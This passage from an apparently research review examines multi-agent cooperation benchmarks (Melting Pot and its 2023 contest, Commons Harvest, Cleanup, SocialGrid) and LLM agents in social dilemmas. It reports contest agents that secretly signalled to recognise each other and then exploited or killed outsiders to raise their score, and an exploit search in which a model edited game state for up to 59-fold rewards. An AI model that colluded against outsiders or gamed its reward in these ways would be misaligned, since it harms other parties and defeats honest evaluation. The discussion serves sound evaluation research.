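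This worked because the same units started in the same places every time. Ellis and colleagues' new version randomises the teams and starting positions, and the blind agents didn't learn a good policy on any of its maps.

A high joint score may therefore come from a private convention or a fixed script. Both are fairly easy to check for. Researchers can swap in partners from a separate training run, which is the idea behind Melting Pot, and they can change the starting conditions or hide the observations that agents supposedly rely on. If the score stays high when the agents can't see each other, it isn't evidence that they were responding to each other.

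### Do LLM agents have the same problem?

An LLM agent that developers have only prompted has no training partner in the testbed to overfit to, but its habits could still match only those of its own copies. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. The first player sees an animal and can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees it too. The first player can instead signal by turning a light on or off, which loses no points, or end the game for 1 point. The second player gains 10 points for the team by naming the animal correctly, loses 10 by naming it incorrectly, or receives 0.5 for not guessing.

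Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the second player guesses and reads the light as intended with probability p, signalling earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points. This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog, so strangers should remove the wall.

Pairs of different models mostly scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well when paired with itself. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog and called this "the natural convention". Gemini's score with itself closely resembles the self-play scores in Overcooked, because it reflects a convention that fails with partners that don't share it.

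Most of the other models were less consistent. Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy, which should have made any stable habit useful. Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave the partner no information about the animal. Renaming the light's settings or translating the game into German also changed what models did, although the payoffs were the same. The typical LLM failure here was to assume a convention that the model didn't have, whereas the self-play agents in Overcooked had conventions that were too rigid.

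Greater capability doesn't clearly fix this. The small Qwen3-14B found the best strategy, while a much larger Qwen model didn't. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact failures may not persist.

 The tests of different models together also cover only a few games.

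Some results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, are more encouraging. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and the rest o4-mini scored in between, whereas mixing reinforcement-learning agents usually makes scores collapse. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models, but it makes sense that models trained on text about the same human conventions would be more compatible than networks that learned from scratch. That shared background doesn't always help. In a small version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that one player often assumed a well-known human convention while its partner didn't.

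Copies of one model aren't automatically good partners either. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), they do well in games where both should choose the same action, and badly where they need to take different roles, since identical reasoning gives them no way to decide who does what. Copies that can talk to each other still have trouble coordinating. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) split the information for a task between two agents running on the same model and compared them with a single agent that had to combine both halves. Across eleven models, coordination accounted for 80–86% of the performance lost by splitting the task, and the difficulty of combining the information accounted for the rest.

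Hayler and colleagues gave all agents the same short written principles, which told them to avoid any convention they could swap for an equivalent one. In Cat & Dog, the agents then consistently removed the wall. In tests of nine games with copies of the same model, the principles reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the principles also made agents too cautious in games where partners had time to establish a convention as they played. The remedy also requires separate developers to agree on the same text, though this is easier than sharing a model.

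If a company's agents will deal with other firms' agents, testing them with their own copies therefore gives weak evidence, whether the results are good or bad. Such a test can miss a clash of conventions, as with Gemini, or exaggerate a problem that more varied partners wouldn't have, such as two copies trying to take the same role. The Overcooked result would apply more directly if developers trained models to work with copies of themselves, for example as teams of subagents. That would also be self-play, so there would be the same reason to expect higher scores within the team than with other partners.

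## Melting Pot and its 2023 contest

Agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves may treat strangers badly or let strangers exploit them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of games that tests for both. Its motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers and avoid habits that are harmless in a few cars but cause chaos when most cars share them. A company that releases several thousand LLM agents has much the same problem.

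### The protocol

Melting Pot separates the physical world of a game from the agents in it. The **substrate** is the map, the objects and the rules. The **focal population** is the group of agents under test, and the **background population** consists of unfamiliar agents that fill the remaining places. A substrate combined with a background population makes a **scenario**. A test has three steps:

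1. Developers train a focal population on the substrate. They can use any method and as much practice as they like, but they may not train with the background agents from the test.
2. Evaluators fill some of the places with agents drawn from the focal population and the rest with background agents. The focal agents get no further training.
3. Evaluators average the returns (total rewards) of the focal players.

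The score is the focal per-capita return,

R̄ = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is the return of player i, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. What the background players earn doesn't count, which turned out to matter a great deal in the contest.

In **resident mode**, focal players outnumber background players, so the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers join. In **visitor mode**, focal players are the minority and may have to adapt to local habits. For example, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green ones. The four are too few to change the convention, so they have to go along with it.

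Developers don't know in advance how many of their agents will play, and evaluators draw each one independently. They therefore can't train one agent to clean and another to harvest and count on getting one of each. Leibo and colleagues also ran games in which every player was a copy of the same agent. In a game about chemical reactions, one training method did well in the other tests but badly when every player was a copy, because some of its agents had learned specialised roles that relied on others doing the rest.

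Melting Pot tests agents with new partners on maps they already know from training. The 2022 version has over 50 maps, called substrates, and over 250 scenarios, but developers can train a separate population for each map. A deployed LLM agent will often meet an unfamiliar partner and an unfamiliar task at the same time, so even an excellent score would cover only part of what its owner needs to know.

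### Background bots and early results

Making a background agent, or bot, also takes three steps. The designer decides how the bot should behave and chooses rewards to produce that behaviour. This is easier than the focal agents' task, because the designer can reward any event in the game, such as one player zapping another. For more complex behaviour, the designer trains several simple habits and writes a short script that switches between them. One bot in Cleanup, for instance, cleans only when other players are cleaning. After training, the designer runs 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejects any bot that doesn't behave as intended.

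The resulting bots behave in fairly simple ways. Some always cooperate, some always free-ride, and some cooperate until another player defects against them and then retaliate for the rest of the game. This makes results easier to interpret, since researchers know what kinds of players the focal agents face. It also limits how much researchers can learn from the results about LLM agents from other companies, which may negotiate, make promises or change their approach halfway through.

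The first Melting Pot experiments found weaknesses that self-play had hidden. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others, called prosocial, on the group's average reward. In two coordination games, prosocial agents from two of the training methods scored about as well as the selfish versions in self-play, but came closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

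To compare Melting Pot scenarios, researchers rescale returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent usually acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. Agapiou and colleagues point out that these rescaled scores can mislead. In a coin-collecting game, random play was so bad that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent partners.

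### The contest

The contest ran in 2023, and Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, reported the results. Entrants had to submit a focal population for each of four games:

| Game | Players | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 7 | Somebody has to clean the water before anyone can eat |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect "cooperate" or "defect" items, which determine their payoffs when they meet |
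| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn reward by claiming walls, and can share the map peacefully or attack each other |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster if most are the same colour, but players prefer different colours |

In the last game, an unripe berry ripens on each step with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of berry plants of its colour. The 348 plants start as 116 of each colour, so the probability starts at 0.00058. If all 348 were the same colour, it would be 0.00174, three times as high. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other, so even players who prefer a different colour could score more if all the plants were one colour than if the colours stayed evenly mixed.

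The contest had three phases. Teams first developed their agents on 22 public scenarios, with access to the bots' code. The organisers then created 51 new scenarios and, for ten days, let teams see their scores on 12 of them and revise their agents. In the final phase, each of 23 teams chose up to three existing submissions, which the organisers ran on all 51 scenarios. Most submissions played 80 episodes of each scenario, although according to a later analysis eight weaker ones played only 20. Teams had therefore already received feedback on almost a quarter of the scenarios used in the final test.

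Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline. That is real progress, but the baselines were modest. Agapiou and colleagues had described them as roughly the level of off-the-shelf methods and said they hadn't tuned them carefully. The ranking was quite precise, so if it was misleading, the cause was not a lack of data. The teams' 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the top and bottom quarters of the runs, although the scores moved closer together.

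### How the winning entry worked

The top-ranked entry used no machine learning. Its developers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, watched how the rules performed and kept improving them. The agents navigated with breadth-first search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* also describes how focal agents recognised each other. In Territory: Rooms, each focal agent began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so a neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background player. An agent could see only about four of the eight other players at the start, so any two focal agents that met later also fired this beam as a greeting. To catch impostors, the rules treated any player that fired the beam more than eight times as a background player, since an agent needs to greet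 at most eight others. Focal agents then tried to get background players within range of their weapon while staying out of range themselves.

In Cleanup, the focal agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest became harvesters. Dividing the work after the game starts gets around the rule against fixed roles. This is a sensible solution, and Melting Pot is meant to allow it. But agents can also use the same kind of line-up to take advantage of outsiders. In another example from the appendix, the background agents would clean if a focal agent started to. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the background agents to clean, and then switched to eating apples full-time.

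Several other teams had the same idea. One tried to make its agents turn blue, an unpopular colour in the berry game, so that they could recognise each other, but it had mixed up the colour codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day. Another team thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal players and defect against background players. It couldn't reliably use the images to tell the two groups apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

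### Why the score rewarded this

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. They found that teams with high returns for the focal players often left the background players with low ones. The problem was worse for agents that followed hand-written rules than for trained agents. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

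A small example with invented numbers shows why this pays. Three players have 90 walls to claim, each worth 1 point. Two of the players are focal and one is an outsider. They can split the walls evenly, or the focal players can remove the outsider early on, in a fight that destroys eight walls:

| | Focal player 1 | Focal player 2 | Outsider | Focal average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Split evenly** | 30 | 30 | 30 | **30** | 90 |
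| **Remove the outsider** | 40 | 40 | 2 | **40** | 82 |

The attack raises the contest score by a third, although it ruins the outsider and lowers the group's total return. Scoring by the total would correct this, but it would fail if the fight destroyed nothing. The focal players could then earn 44 each, and the total would be 90 with or without the attack, so the harm would show only in the outsider's own return.

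The organisers had tried to prevent this by using only scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, but that didn't mean it had to do so to score well. In the public scenarios for Territory: Rooms, the background players were either aggressors or bots that did nothing, so a team that practised on them could gain a lot by attacking first and nothing by earning a stranger's trust.

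Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal average because they wanted one measure for the whole suite, and the total return is always zero in purely competitive games, where one player's gain is another's loss. But none of the four contest games was purely competitive. The 2021 paper had already proposed the background players' return as a secondary measure, to indicate how agents might affect people. In its experiments, background players earned more on average when the focal agents were prosocial.

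The background return would be a poor target by itself, because an agent could raise it by letting free-riders do whatever they like. It is much more informative alongside the focal return. If both are high, the agents are probably cooperating with outsiders, but if the focal return is high and the background return is low, the agents may be exploiting the outsiders.

### The organisers' three lessons

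Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players. Their first lesson was that this assumption didn't extend to agents with hand-written rules, which overfitted more to the focal score, since anyone who has read the contest rules knows that there are two groups and that only the focal group's score counts.

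The second lesson was that averaging across games let the top two teams offset very bad results in some games with extremely good results in others. Ranking teams game by game would have made this harder. More varied scenarios would also have helped, because the final ones were more similar to the public ones than the organisers had expected. The third lesson was to use several measures of social welfare, which would have better discouraged antisocial strategies.

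The contest shows what developers may build when they maximise the average return of their own agents, but it doesn't show that agents left to themselves will form gangs. People designed the recognition signals and the attacks, and the killing of the outsider is a single recorded example. Companies that deploy LLM agents have a similar incentive to the contest's developers, since their customers pay for their own results, not strangers'. LLM agents could also recognise each other more easily, because they can exchange messages, whereas contest agents had to signal through movements and beams. A company that wants to check whether its agents form gangs should test them as both residents and visitors, and record what happens to everyone else.

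### Ability profiles

Low background returns show that high-scoring teams often did little for others, but not what the score was measuring instead. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated this using measurement layouts, statistical models that infer a system's abilities from which tasks it does well on.

The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores, on the reasoning that a real demand should make a task harder. This left seven. For each submission, the model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a "base chance" ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of seven factors:

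Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and λⱼ = ρ if it doesn't.

Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. Here are some of the estimates for the winning submission and for one from a lower-ranked team. The last two rows apply the formula to them:

| | Winner | Lower-ranked submission |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
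| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Coping as a visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score if only reciprocity is needed | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The winner is ahead when a scenario makes none of the seven demands and behind when it requires reciprocity. The base chances differ only slightly, but the difference compounds because, with no demands, the base chance enters the product seven times. Across submissions, Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring ones had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This pattern also held for several trained submissions with high base chances, so the problem may not have been limited to hand-written rules.

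This is evidence of poor construct validity, because part of a score meant to measure cooperation came from general competence in scenarios that hardly required cooperation. The winner did show some social ability, since its estimate for coping as a visitor was close to the maximum.

The profiles also have construct validity problems. The model estimates "reciprocity" from focal returns in scenarios that the organisers labelled as needing it, so an agent could get a high estimate by exploiting outsiders in those scenarios. The labels for partner choice, time pressure and ostracism appear in exactly the same scenarios, so these data can't separate them. The model also doesn't account for which game each scenario belongs to, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier analysis of eight submissions, Trivedi and colleagues found that the winner was the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma,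 so its low reciprocity estimate may partly reflect trouble with that one game.

In the earlier analysis, the profiles predicted scores on scenarios left out of the fitting better than each team's average score did, with a mean squared error of 0.025 compared with 0.042. A standard machine-learning model reduced the error to 0.012, but it doesn't estimate abilities. The profiles are therefore useful for finding out where a total score comes from, but much less reliable as a measure of how prosocial an agent is.

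### How hard is Melting Pot now?

In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues defended the suite, noting that many teams had improved on published results and that most scenarios left plenty of room for higher scores. They concluded that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem". Their conclusion was about agents that mostly learned from pixels or followed hand-written rules.

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent on GPT-4 that guesses the other players' strategies, uses each guess to predict their next moves and keeps the guesses that predict well. They tested it on 30 scenarios from four Melting Pot games. It beat the reinforcement-learning agents in three of the games. One of these was a version of rock-paper-scissors, where a reinforcement-learning agent trained with a method designed for an earlier version of the game scored close to zero in every scenario. In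 the prisoner's dilemma, the agent trained with that method earned more overall than the GPT-4 agent, probably because the GPT-4 agent wasted time on long detours to collect items.

The two kinds of agent weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Cross and colleagues gave their LLM agents the rules of each game, a text description of the map and a program that planned their routes, while the trained agents had to learn all of this from images and rewards. Still, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models should be better at recognising a simple bot's strategy from its behaviour, so the scenarios that agents failed in 2023 may no longer be hard.

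Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because it mostly uses parts of the suite for other purposes. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a normalised return of 100% in Cleanup and two other games. But in each game the best method gets 100% and the worst gets 0%, so the figure seems to mean that the method was the best of those compared, not that it solved the game. The paper's learning curves also don't show how the agents would do with strangers. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) aims at cooperation with new partners, but uses a two-player version of one mining game. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five games and tests them on a sixth, which is different from meeting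 new partners on a familiar map. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games to test whether characters with different personalities remain distinguishable.

Speed may be one reason for this piecemeal use. *SocialJax* (2025), a faster suite of social dilemma games, notes that the existing environments run on ordinary processors, which limits how quickly agents can train. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest organisers' text-based successor, which uses language-model agents and keeps the resident and visitor modes. None of these results comes from the contest's 51 scenarios, so they can't show how a current model would score there. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of cooperation if it counted only the focal players.

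## Language models in gridworld dilemmas

The most direct way to check whether gridworld results apply to language models is to put language models in the same gridworld. A reinforcement-learning agent in Melting Pot usually sees an image and chooses whether to move or fire a beam at every step, while a language model reads and writes text. Researchers therefore have to decide how to describe the map, which actions to offer and how much of the work to leave to ordinary software, and these decisions can matter as much as the choice of model.

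### Commons Harvest with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, used Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's game about a shared orchard. Apples are worth 1 point each and grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If none remain within two cells, nothing grows back, so an agent that eats the last apple in a connected patch destroys that patch permanently. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for five steps.

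Mosquera and colleagues first considered showing the models the map as a matrix of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about positions in it. They therefore wrote a program that describes each visible object in a sentence with coordinates, such as an apple at [9, 20] that belongs to tree 6. They also replaced single movements with four high-level actions: immobilise a named player, go to a position, explore, or stay put. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection.

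The main experiment had three agents and six trees, usually with a limit of 100 rounds. In one condition the agents had no assigned personality. In the other four, their prompts told them to be cooperative or selfish, with or without a definition of what that meant in this game. Each condition had ten runs, which is few, but a run cost $7 to $16 on average and took about two hours or more.

The agents instructed to cooperate earned the least, those without a personality earned the most, and the selfish ones came in between. Mosquera and colleagues attribute the cooperative agents' low earnings mainly to their reluctance to use the beam. Immobilising a player with it is the only direct way to stop that player from stripping a tree. It also leaves fewer agents harvesting at once, which is how tagging helped the shared orchard of Perolat and colleagues to recover. The cooperative agents gave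 up this protection and weren't noticeably more careful with the trees. When the nearest apple was the last one on its tree, agents in all five conditions moved towards it about equally often.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no runs without the beam, which would have tested it directly. The conditions were also less distinct than their names imply, because the planning prompt asked every agent, including the cooperative ones, for a plan to maximise its own long-term wellbeing. And the beam is described in the prompts as an "attack", a word that a reinforcement-learning agent never sees but that may lead a model playing a cooperative character to avoid the beam, whatever it does. The safest conclusion is that telling these models to "be cooperative" made them gentler with each other but no better at looking after the orchard.

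In another scenario, Mosquera and colleagues told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the orchard. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro, compared with about 50% if each had chosen at random between its two possible targets. The models could use information about a player's reputation when the prompt supplied it.

It is less clear that the agents could have worked this out for themselves. In one test, two agents played against two reinforcement-learning bots without being warned that the bots harvested greedily. The bots earned more on average, although at least one agent beat a bot in half of the runs. These scores are too old for a company to learn much from them about current models, but the example of an instruction to cooperate that lowered everyone's reward is still useful.

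### The same dilemma with current models

Guo and colleagues built a version of Commons Harvest in addition to the version of Cleanup described earlier. Five agents play five rounds of up to 400 steps on the same map. The apples come in several colours and ripen over time, and agents have to discover how many points each colour is worth at each stage. The prompt includes the rule that a patch eaten bare never regrows, so any agents that strip the orchard do so after being told the rule.

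In teams of five copies, every model exhausted the orchard before the end of every round. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it productive for much longer than the others, and only Claude and GPT-6-Sol clearly beat a simple script that ate apples as fast as possible. Here are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Average return |
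|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |

The models knew similar shares of the payoffs, so differences in knowledge can't explain much of the gap in returns. But the third column reflects more than skill, because an agent that expects a rival to take an apple has a good reason to eat it early, even if it knows the apple would be worth more later.

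Claude's notes show this kind of reasoning. After the first round, one agent wrote "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second round. From the third round on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile, because the others, which were copies of the same model with the same prompt, would strip the patches anyway.

Guo and colleagues then put one Claude agent in a group with four other models. Claude's return fell to the level of the others, and the orchard died as quickly as it did without Claude. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow. The model and its skills were the same, so the change must have come from its partners. So it is risky to call a model "restrained" based on games with its own copies.

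The same five models produced a different result in Cleanup. Claude kept cleaning even after it noticed that another agent never did, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself. But the group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

The Schelling diagrams that Guo and colleagues estimated with GPT-6-Luna fit this contrast. In Harvest, an agent earned more by defecting however many others cooperated, while in Cleanup it earned more by cooperating if nobody else did. This is some evidence that the old analysis of incentives still helps predict where cooperation will break down. But the evidence comes from three maps per game and one combination of models, and the diagrams describe a different model from the one whose behaviour they are supposed to explain.

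### Programs instead of players

A language model can also write the code that controls the agents. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) had models write a Python function that takes the complete state of the game and an agent's number and returns that agent's next action. All the agents then run the same function. The model receives the results, revises its code and tries again, three times in all.

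Gallego measures efficiency as

U = (1/H) · Σ Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and H is the length of the game, here 1,000 steps. U is therefore the whole group's reward per step. In Cleanup with ten agents, a simple reinforcement learner scored −0.16, so the group lost more points than it gained (each use of the cleaning beam costs 1 point in this version). Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs scored 1.79 when the feedback contained only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also covered equality and how long the apples lasted.

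Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward can mean either too few cleaners, which leaves the orchard without apples, or too many, who give up reward to clean without adding much. The extra measures give the model the information to distinguish these two mistakes. This does not show that language models are more cooperative than reward-trained agents, since the programs could read the whole map and call a ready-made pathfinding function.

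In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego added a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the role of a researcher. It rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions for the model that wrote the programs, ran the games and kept only the changes that raised the score. In some runs the score was efficiency. In others it was the return of the worst-off agent, an objective known as maximin. These are the averages for Cleanup (an equality of 1 means that everyone earned the same):

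| Program writer and objective | Efficiency | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original setup | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini, efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original setup | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet, efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet, maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

These are large gains. The fairness objective lowered the efficiency of Sonnet's programs by about 18% but had almost no effect on the efficiency of Gemini's. Each optimised row averages only two runs. In Gathering, where nobody has to clean, the programs became nearly equal without a fairness objective.

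The code explains the differences in Cleanup. In the best run for efficiency, the lowest-numbered agents always did the cleaning. Agents 0 and 1 cleaned even when the river was almost clear, and others joined them as waste built up. The average agent earned 325 points, while the worst-off lost 182.

In the best maximin run, agents took turns. At step t, agent i computes

r = (i + ⌊t/50⌋) mod 10

and cleans if r is 1, 4 or 8. Agents 1, 4 and 8 therefore start. After 50 steps agents 0, 3 and 7 take over, and 50 steps later it is the turn of agents 2, 6 and 9. Over the whole game, each agent is on duty for 300 of the 1,000 steps.

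The model that wrote this program got the idea of rotation from its prompt, where Claude, acting as the researcher, had put a nearly identical formula. Claude's own instructions contained no such formula and didn't connect rotation with fairness. Claude wrote rotation into the prompt in three of the four maximin runs, and in the fourth it had all the agents switch between cleaning and collecting at the same time. It added no fairness mechanism in any of the efficiency runs. This is decent evidence that a language model can invent a fair division of labour when asked for one, and that it may not do so when the objective is total output.

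One program controls all ten agents, so no agent weighs its own reward against the group's, and the social dilemma becomes a problem of coordination and scheduling. As Gallego recognises, the result therefore isn't evidence that agents would keep to the cleaning rotation out of self-interest. The rotation also relies on a shared clock, a unique number for each agent and identical code. If the agents had different owners, one owner could edit its copy to skip every turn. Its agent would then lose up to 300 fewer points from cleaning and have more time to collect apples. The experiments never include such an agent, so they can't show whether the rotation would survive one.

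### SocialGrid: lost agents and hidden impostors

Agents in a gridworld dilemma also have to find their way around. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin et al., 2026) tests this with a game based on *Among Us*. Crewmates walk between rooms to complete tasks, while hidden impostors try to kill them. At regular intervals, and when someone reports a body, the players vote on whom to eject. Each agent votes on what it has seen, without any discussion, so that models can't make up for poor observation with persuasive talk.

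Shindo and colleagues first ran the game with seven crewmates and no impostors. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only half of its tasks. Common failures included standing still, walking back and forth and repeating an action that didn't work. They then added a "planning oracle", a pathfinding program that puts the best next move into the prompt. All the models improved, but only GPT-OSS-120B completed every task.

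Next, six models played against each other with the oracle on, in games with five crewmates and two impostors. The impostors won about 92.7% of the games. On average, 29.9% of the crewmates' votes went to an impostor, compared with 33% for random voting. Shindo and colleagues conclude that social reasoning remains a bottleneck even with help on navigation, and that larger models are no better at it.

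The first part of that conclusion may be right for these models, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The 33% figure is the chance that a random vote picks one of two impostors among six other players. That chance rises to 40% (2/5) after one crewmate dies and 50% (2/4) after two die. In a separate analysis of 64,184 votes in the same paper, overall accuracy was 40.2%. Without knowing how many players were alive at each vote, it is hard to tell whether the models did better or worse than guessing.

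It is also unclear how well anyone could have done. Agents saw only a small area around themselves, and in about 16% of votes they said they had no real evidence. About an eighth of the votes cited something concrete, such as a killing, and roughly half of these were correct. That is better than the other votes but still poor, so a lack of evidence doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Shindo and colleagues don't report a score for people or for a program that made the best possible use of the same observations, either of which would help to separate bad reasoning from missing information.

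They point out that voting accuracy stayed about the same as they increased the number of rooms from 4 to 16, while task performance fell. They take this as confirmation that poor navigation doesn't cause the poor voting. But accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much, so one would expect it to stay about the same whether or not poor navigation was the cause.

The results are also weak evidence about current frontier models, because the comparisons used only open models with between 14 and 120 billion parameters. Shindo and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on its low reasoning setting and switched reasoning off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and limiting reasoning this way is a serious handicap in a game about inference.

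The oracle was meant to isolate social reasoning, but it helped the impostors too, by giving them routes to visible crewmates. The paper's comparison shows that this shifted the game in their favour. The authors interpret the impostors' high win rate as a sign of weak navigation and planning, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect game settings such as the waiting time between kills.

### Inability, unwillingness and the interface

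Researchers usually run cooperation experiments to learn about an agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. If the agent isn't competent enough to do otherwise, its behaviour reveals very little about its disposition. This competence confound can make an agent's disposition look better or worse than it is.

In an extreme case from Gallego's tests, the first Cleanup programs written by a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, fired the cleaning beam constantly and never collected an apple. Each of the ten agents lost 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. A measure of altruism based only on cleaning would rate these agents as perfectly altruistic, even though their behavior came from a bad program. In Gathering, Gemma's first program did not call the pathfinding function properly, so every agent earned nothing and the equality score was a perfect 1.

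Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. In the Cleanup experiments of Guo and colleagues, teams of Qwen3.5-4B took an average of 324 of the 400 steps in the first round to clear any waste. A researcher who saw only the amount of cleaning could wrongly conclude that they were free-riding.

One way to check whether agents can cooperate is to tell them to. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-6-Luna when they estimated their Schelling diagrams. Groups of agents told to care about everyone earned more than groups of agents told to care only about themselves, so the model could evidently cooperate. Inability is therefore an unlikely explanation for why Luna later cleaned less and less under neutral instructions. The decline over time is also evidence against inability, since a model that cleaned in the second round knew how to clean in the fifth. Neither check works for an agent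 that performs badly under every set of instructions, and the only reasonable conclusion then is that the test didn't measure disposition.

Making a game easier to play can compensate for low competence, but it can also produce an interface confound, in which the adapted game is no longer the one that earlier agents played. In the original Gathering, an agent had to learn to hit a moving target, and Leibo and colleagues thought this difficulty might explain why larger networks were more aggressive. In the Commons Harvest of Mosquera and colleagues, a model immobilises a player by choosing that action from a menu. Rates of aggression in the two kinds of game therefore aren't comparable, even though both have a beam and apples. The text descriptions also group the apples into numbered trees and give the number left on each, which is much of what an agent needs to notice before it can conserve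 them. The software of Guo and colleagues gives even more help by recording every rule an agent has discovered and listing what each available move would do.

Writing programs changes the game most, because Gallego's functions receive the game's internal state as an object that code can alter. Players in the original Cleanup could not edit the game's state directly. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five, some of which raised rewards by up to 59 times while also improving the measures of social welfare. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs.

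Hayler and colleagues use very small games and plain scaffolds. They argue that complex environments make it hard to locate the cause of a failure, and that independently developed agents are unlikely to share specialised scaffolding. In their small games, such as Cat & Dog, getting lost on a map can't explain why frontier models failed. But these games leave out the long sequences of moves that distinguish Cleanup from a payoff table.

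Researchers who want to keep the long sequences can still find out what an adapted interface has changed. They can estimate the payoffs again with the new interface, as Guo and colleagues did, or rerun the game with neutral names for the actions. In Commons Harvest, neutral names would show whether the cooperative agents were avoiding the beam or the word "attack".

An adapted interface can also be closer to the target than the original. The company's several thousand agents won't need to walk around walls. They will book, pay and send messages through software, and the command "immobilise this player" is more like a software call than a series of turns and steps is. Navigation failures in SocialGrid are therefore weak evidence about those agents, and removing navigation may make a test more relevant. The test should then give agents the tools and information they will have when deployed,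 including any means of punishing or excluding each other.

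## The Concordia contest: the Melting Pot protocol in text

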